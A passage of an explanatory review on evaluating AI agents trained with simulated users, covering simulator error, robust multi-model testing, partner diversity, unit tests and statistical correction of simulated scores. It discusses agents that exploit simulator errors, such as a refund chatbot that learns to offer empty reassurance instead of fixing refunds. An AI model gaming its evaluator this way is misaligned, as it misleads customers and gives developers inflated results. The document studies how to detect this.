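Another exploratory experiment by Bao and colleagues gives testers reason to be wary of a single comparison. They trained agents with either a smaller or a larger language model as the user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own training partner than the other agent did, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the order had reversed. An advantage with a familiar user usually suggests overfitting, but this one disappeared with further training. In *LOGIGEN*, the problem appeared only after further training.

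### Whether a better simulator removes the problem

In the refund example, sorting out the refund is actually 40 points better than empty reassurance. If the simulated customer overrates reassurance by less than 40 points, training still teaches the agent to sort out the refund. A simulator accurate enough to keep the error below 40 points would therefore have removed the problem.

If the error is 45 points, reassurance satisfies 65% of simulated customers, compared with 60% for sorting out the refund. The chatbot still learns to reassure customers instead of sorting out their refunds, but more slowly. In the simplest form of RL, learning this would take about six times as long as with the original simulator, where reassurance was 30 points ahead. A tester who stopped training early might think the better simulator had solved the problem.

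The simulator must be more accurate when the better approach has a smaller advantage. If two approaches differ by only three points with real people, a four-point error in the simulator is enough to teach the agent the worse one. An agent that writes freely can also try a huge number of approaches, and this search favours the ones whose scores the simulator inflates most, as happens when picking the best of many agents.

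None of the studies trained agents long enough with simulators of different quality, and tested them on enough people, to show which of these cases is typical. Suh and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a better simulator helps. But they stopped training when the reward levelled off, and they warn that their fitted simulator, which learned from conversations with older assistants, could become unrealistic as the new assistant changes. Carroll and colleagues also expect RL to exploit the errors a cloned player makes in unfamiliar situations.

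More varied replies may help even if they are no more humanlike. Zeng and colleagues got better results with another simulated user just by raising its temperature. Differences in temperature can't explain the results of Suh and colleagues' experiment, where all the simulated users had the same temperature. But variety may still have contributed, because a fitted model can produce more varied replies at the same temperature.

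Carroll et al. and Suh et al. both suggest refitting the simulator during training, much as Koster et al. did with the investment game. Some participants would then interact with an agent that has just learned something bad.

Suh and colleagues also propose starting from real conversations and simulating only the next few turns, but training an agent this way limits what it can learn. If training covers only one or two turns after a clarifying question, the agent may never learn that asking it would have helped later.

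## Testing with several models and a sample of real people

A test on simulated people can be useful even though no model is right in every case, as long as its conclusion doesn't depend on one particular model. The easiest way to check this is to repeat the test with a different model.

### Three models of the same students

Researchers who build tutoring programs faced this problem well before they had large language models. Doroudi recounts in *Where's The Reward?* how a team fitted a model called G-SCOPE to records from a program that teaches fractions, then used the model to design an adaptive policy for choosing each student's next exercise. Simulated students scored 9.1 out of 16 on the final test with this policy and 5.9 with the standard fixed-order curriculum. Real students scored 4.9 with the adaptive policy and 5.5 with the standard curriculum.

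The model's forecast was 0.4 points too high for the standard curriculum but 4.2 points too high for the adaptive policy. A check on the standard curriculum alone would therefore have made the model seem accurate. The researchers had derived the adaptive policy from the model, so the policy could exploit any model errors that raised its score.

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, the same team (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposed simulating each policy with several student models, including some that weren't used to design it. They added two models to the failed experiment. The first, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not, and each answer as imperfect evidence of whether the student has learned it. The second, deep knowledge tracing, is a neural network that predicts a student's next answer from the earlier ones.

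| Students | Standard curriculum | Adaptive policy | Adaptive policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 | +3.2 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The large lead appears only with the model that the team used to design the policy. A cautious tester could judge a policy by its worst result:

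robust lead = the smallest value, over all the models, of (policy's score − standard score)

Here the robust lead is −1.3, which would have been a good reason not to try the policy on students yet. The models don't have to forecast scores well to be useful in this way. Deep knowledge tracing overestimated scores under the standard curriculum by 4.4 points, but it still correctly indicated a problem with the policy. However, a single bad model can lead testers to reject a good policy under this rule, so they should first discard any model that clearly doesn't fit the records.

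Researchers could also try to do without models by reweighting old records, but this takes a huge number of students if the new policy makes many choices. If an earlier program chose exercises at random, the scores of students who happened to receive the sequence the new policy would have chosen show how well that policy works. With 20 choices between two kinds of exercise, only about one student in a million receives any particular sequence. With 50 choices, about one in a quadrillion does.

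### Errors that the models share

Rival models can all be wrong in the same way, as the team's second experiment showed. The team used the matrix to find a policy that did well across the models. This policy gave students the quickest problems first and skipped those that used only skills the student had already mastered. Real students scored 7.97 with this policy and 8.12 with the standard curriculum. Doroudi says the simulations had not dealt adequately with how long each problem takes each student, or with differences between the students in the experiment and those in the data.

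Testing an agent with several models helps less when the models share errors. Suppose tests with three different models each pass 20% of bad agents. If the models' errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad agents will pass all three tests. But if half of each test's wrong passes come from a flaw that all three models share, at least 10% of bad agents will pass all three, and adding a fourth model with the same flaw won't lower that minimum. Models fitted to the same kind of data, such as Suh and colleagues' two fitted simulators, are likely to share such flaws, and so are many of the language models that developers use to play users.

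Student models may be more trustworthy for simple kinds of learning. Doroudi reviewed 27 studies that compared adaptive teaching policies with other policies on real students, and 14 found a significant benefit from the adaptive policy. In nine of those 14, students learned simple concepts or paired items, such as foreign words and their meanings, compared with only three of the studies that found no significant difference. Psychologists understand these kinds of learning fairly well. However, seven of the 14 successful studies compared the adaptive policy only with random teaching or with another policy produced by RL, which may be easy to beat.

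### Partners that don't resemble people

Another approach is to use partners that differ widely from each other, in the hope that real people will fall within their range. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried this with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play, in the cooking game that Carroll and colleagues had used.

They first trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert, with different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

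In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any rival agent, including one trained with a clone of human players. People also preferred it as a partner. The less skilled training partners were essential. When the researchers trained with only the 32 finished agents, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game with a held-out human clone, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Real players spent much of the game standing still, which an agent trained only with expert copies of itself rarely encounters.

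A later study, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that human data can matter more than this suggests. Eighty people played in two kitchens. In the harder one, players could make onion or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. There, an agent trained with a human clone did better than agents trained with any of three artificial populations, including one made by Fictitious Co-Play. One of the other populations never used tomatoes, so an agent trained with it could not learn to help someone making tomato soup.

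The amount of human data may explain part of the disagreement. Strouse and colleagues had five recorded games per kitchen and used only half of that data for the training clone, while Liang and colleagues had 20 to 50 games. To build their best agent, Liang and colleagues used games between artificial players to train a model that produces partners with many styles, then adjusted the model with human games. The resulting agent scored 60% more than the best existing method in one kitchen and 43% more in the other.

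Because two human clones can share weaknesses, Liang and colleagues judged the clone-trained agents only by their scores with real players.

### New partners in new places

An agent may cope with new partners in a familiar setting and with familiar partners in a new setting, but fail when both are new. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with varied partners but fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with copies of themselves but varied goals coped with new goals, but did worse with new partners. They scored about half as much as agents trained with variety in both when the goals and partners were both new.

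The researchers then had 73 people play the cooking game with six kinds of agent. The agent trained with varied partners and kitchens scored highest, although it had not trained in the two test kitchens and four of the other agents had. The test doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the highest-scoring agent had also been trained to predict what would happen next in the game, and without that training it did worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

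For a customer-service agent, the equivalent would be to test it with impatient customers on ordinary refunds, patient customers on a new return policy, and impatient customers on the new policy. Good results in the first two tests don't guarantee a good result in the third.

### Unit tests for partners

Testing with random combinations can still miss a situation that comes up in one of every 1,000 conversations. A company with 100,000 conversations a month will see that situation about 100 times.

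Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted unit tests from software engineering, which give a program a particular input and check for the right output. For the cooking game, they chose situations where the right response was obvious. If the partner stops moving, as though they had left the keyboard, the agent should take over their tasks. If the partner is carrying soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move. The researchers varied the starting positions in each test and ran the agent 50 times.

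No agent trained with RL passed more than 65% of the tests. A program the researchers designed by hand to plan its own tasks passed 86% of the tests with unusual situations and 95% of the tests with unusual partners, so the trained agents' low scores don't mean that the tests were impossible.

Unit test results often did not match average scores. Starting each training game from a position in a recorded human game made agents pass more unit tests, but their average score with held-out simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Half of those partners were human clones and half were planning programs. Agents trained with a similar mixture earned higher average scores than agents trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the unit tests. Knott and colleagues think the average was higher because the training and test partners were similar.

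In a search for failures, the simulated partner only has to do something that a person might do. It is harder to know what the agent should do in response, and the researchers discarded situations where this was unclear. Such situations are probably much more common in conversation. If a customer stops replying halfway through a refund, the agent could reasonably wait, send a reminder or finish the refund with the information it has. A tester could accept any of several responses, or test only for clear mistakes, such as refunding the order twice.

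The tests also cover only the cases someone thought of. Knott and colleagues looked for more cases by watching their agents play and by playing with them in unusual ways. Companies can add a test for every failure that customers report.

### Stand-ins that developers can't train on

Developers who can run a simulated person as often as they like may tune their agent to it, even if they never train on it directly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) prevent this by keeping the simulated players on their own server. Developers register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. They can build their agent using 3,079 recorded human games, but the other 144,542 games used to build the simulated players stay private.

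The game is Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints so that the team plays cards in the right order. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. The researchers first made simulated players by behaviour cloning. Two clones for the three-player game scored zero in 76% and 66% of games with copies of themselves, because a mistake led to positions they had not learned to handle. Any agent would do badly with such partners, so the test would mostly measure the partners' mistakes.

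The researchers therefore trained the clones further with RL, while penalising them for departing from their original behaviour:

training loss = (1 − β) × RL loss + β × distance from the clone's choices

The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the player must stick to the clone. After this training, the players scored zero in less than half a percent of games. They became slightly worse at predicting people's moves. In the two-player game, the two players' accuracy fell from 66% and 71% to 63%. But they gave hints about as often as people did, and their average scores were 22.6 and 23.0, close to the 23.4 in the released human games.

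RL can also teach a simulated player habits that no person has, and the penalty discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare the simulated players with people in live games. The recorded games come from a website whose users follow elaborate shared conventions, so an agent that does well with the simulated players may still confuse a beginner.

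Fictitious Co-Play did much worse in two-player Hanabi than in the cooking game. An agent trained with 144 varied partners averaged 14.0, while a method that discourages private conventions, and also uses no human data, averaged 21.0. The researchers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, so bad luck may have played a part. But Strouse and colleagues had warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large number of partners. In Hanabi, a hint is useful only if both players interpret it the same way, and there are a huge number of possible conventions.

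A company could run a similar test internally by having a separate team build the simulated customers and limiting how often the agent's developers can use them. The developers would still need ordinary simulated customers for everyday work.

### Correcting the score with real people

None of these checks reveals how far a simulated success rate is from the real one. A tester can estimate that with a fairly small number of people. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated conversations, each about a different task. The tester picks another 100 tasks at random and has both a real person and a simulated person do each one. On these tasks, the agent succeeds with 78% of the simulated people and 62% of the real ones. The simulation was 16 points too optimistic, so the tester lowers the 80% by 16 points:

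corrected rate = 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64

The result is slightly higher than 62% because the 100 tasks seem to have been a little harder than average. The simulated people did worse on them too.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the statistical theory behind this correction for studies with a few real measurements and many machine-learning predictions. *PERRY* (2025) gives the general formula, which adds the average difference between real and predicted results to the average prediction. The method produces valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the predictions arise, so it works even if nobody understands the simulated person's errors.

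How precise the corrected rate is depends on whether the simulated and real people tend to succeed on the same tasks. If r is the correlation between their results, then:

(standard error)² = 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + (V + S − 2r√(VS)) / 100

V = 0.62 × 0.38 is the variance of the real results and S = 0.78 × 0.22 is the variance of the simulated ones. The table shows roughly how the 100 tasks would divide at two values of r:

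| Correlation | Both succeed | Only the simulated person | Only the real person | Neither | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 0.042 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 24 | 8 | 14 | 0.054 |

The 100 real people alone would give an estimated success rate of 62%, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of 52–72%. With a correlation of 0.6, adding the simulation narrows the interval to 56–72%. With a correlation of 0.3, it makes the estimate worse, and the tester would do better to ignore it. The break-even correlation is about 0.45. The uncorrected simulation would give an interval of 78–82%, which is much narrower but almost certainly wrong.

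*PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem of weak predictions by adding a weight w, which it chooses automatically from the data:

corrected rate = 0.62 + w × (0.80 − 0.78)

A weight of 1 applies the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the real people. The best weights are about 0.67 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, which lower the standard errors to 0.039 and 0.046. With the simulation, the 100 people then give an estimate about as precise as 150 people alone would give in the first case and 110 in the second. Adding more simulated conversations would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of people.

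A correlation of 0.6 may be hard to reach with single conversations. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring data, two people with the same problem and assistant got different results 35.3% of the time, so the correlation between them was at most about 0.3. If a perfect simulated person had that correlation with real people, and the success rate was 62%, the full correction would have a standard error of 0.058, which is larger than the standard error from using people alone.

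Testers can reduce this problem by running the simulation many times on each of the 100 tasks and using the average success rate for each task. This removes the random variation in the simulated conversations but not in the real ones. In the same example, it lowers the standard error to about 0.042.

The correction also depends on who takes part and how the tester measures success. If the 100 people are paid volunteers who misread their instructions, the corrected rate will describe volunteers like them. The correction will also be wrong for harder tasks if the tester gives people easy ones.

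The 16-point correction applies only to the agent the people used. If the developers train a new version on the same simulated person, the new version's score may be too high by much more than 16 points, and they will need a new sample of people to find out.
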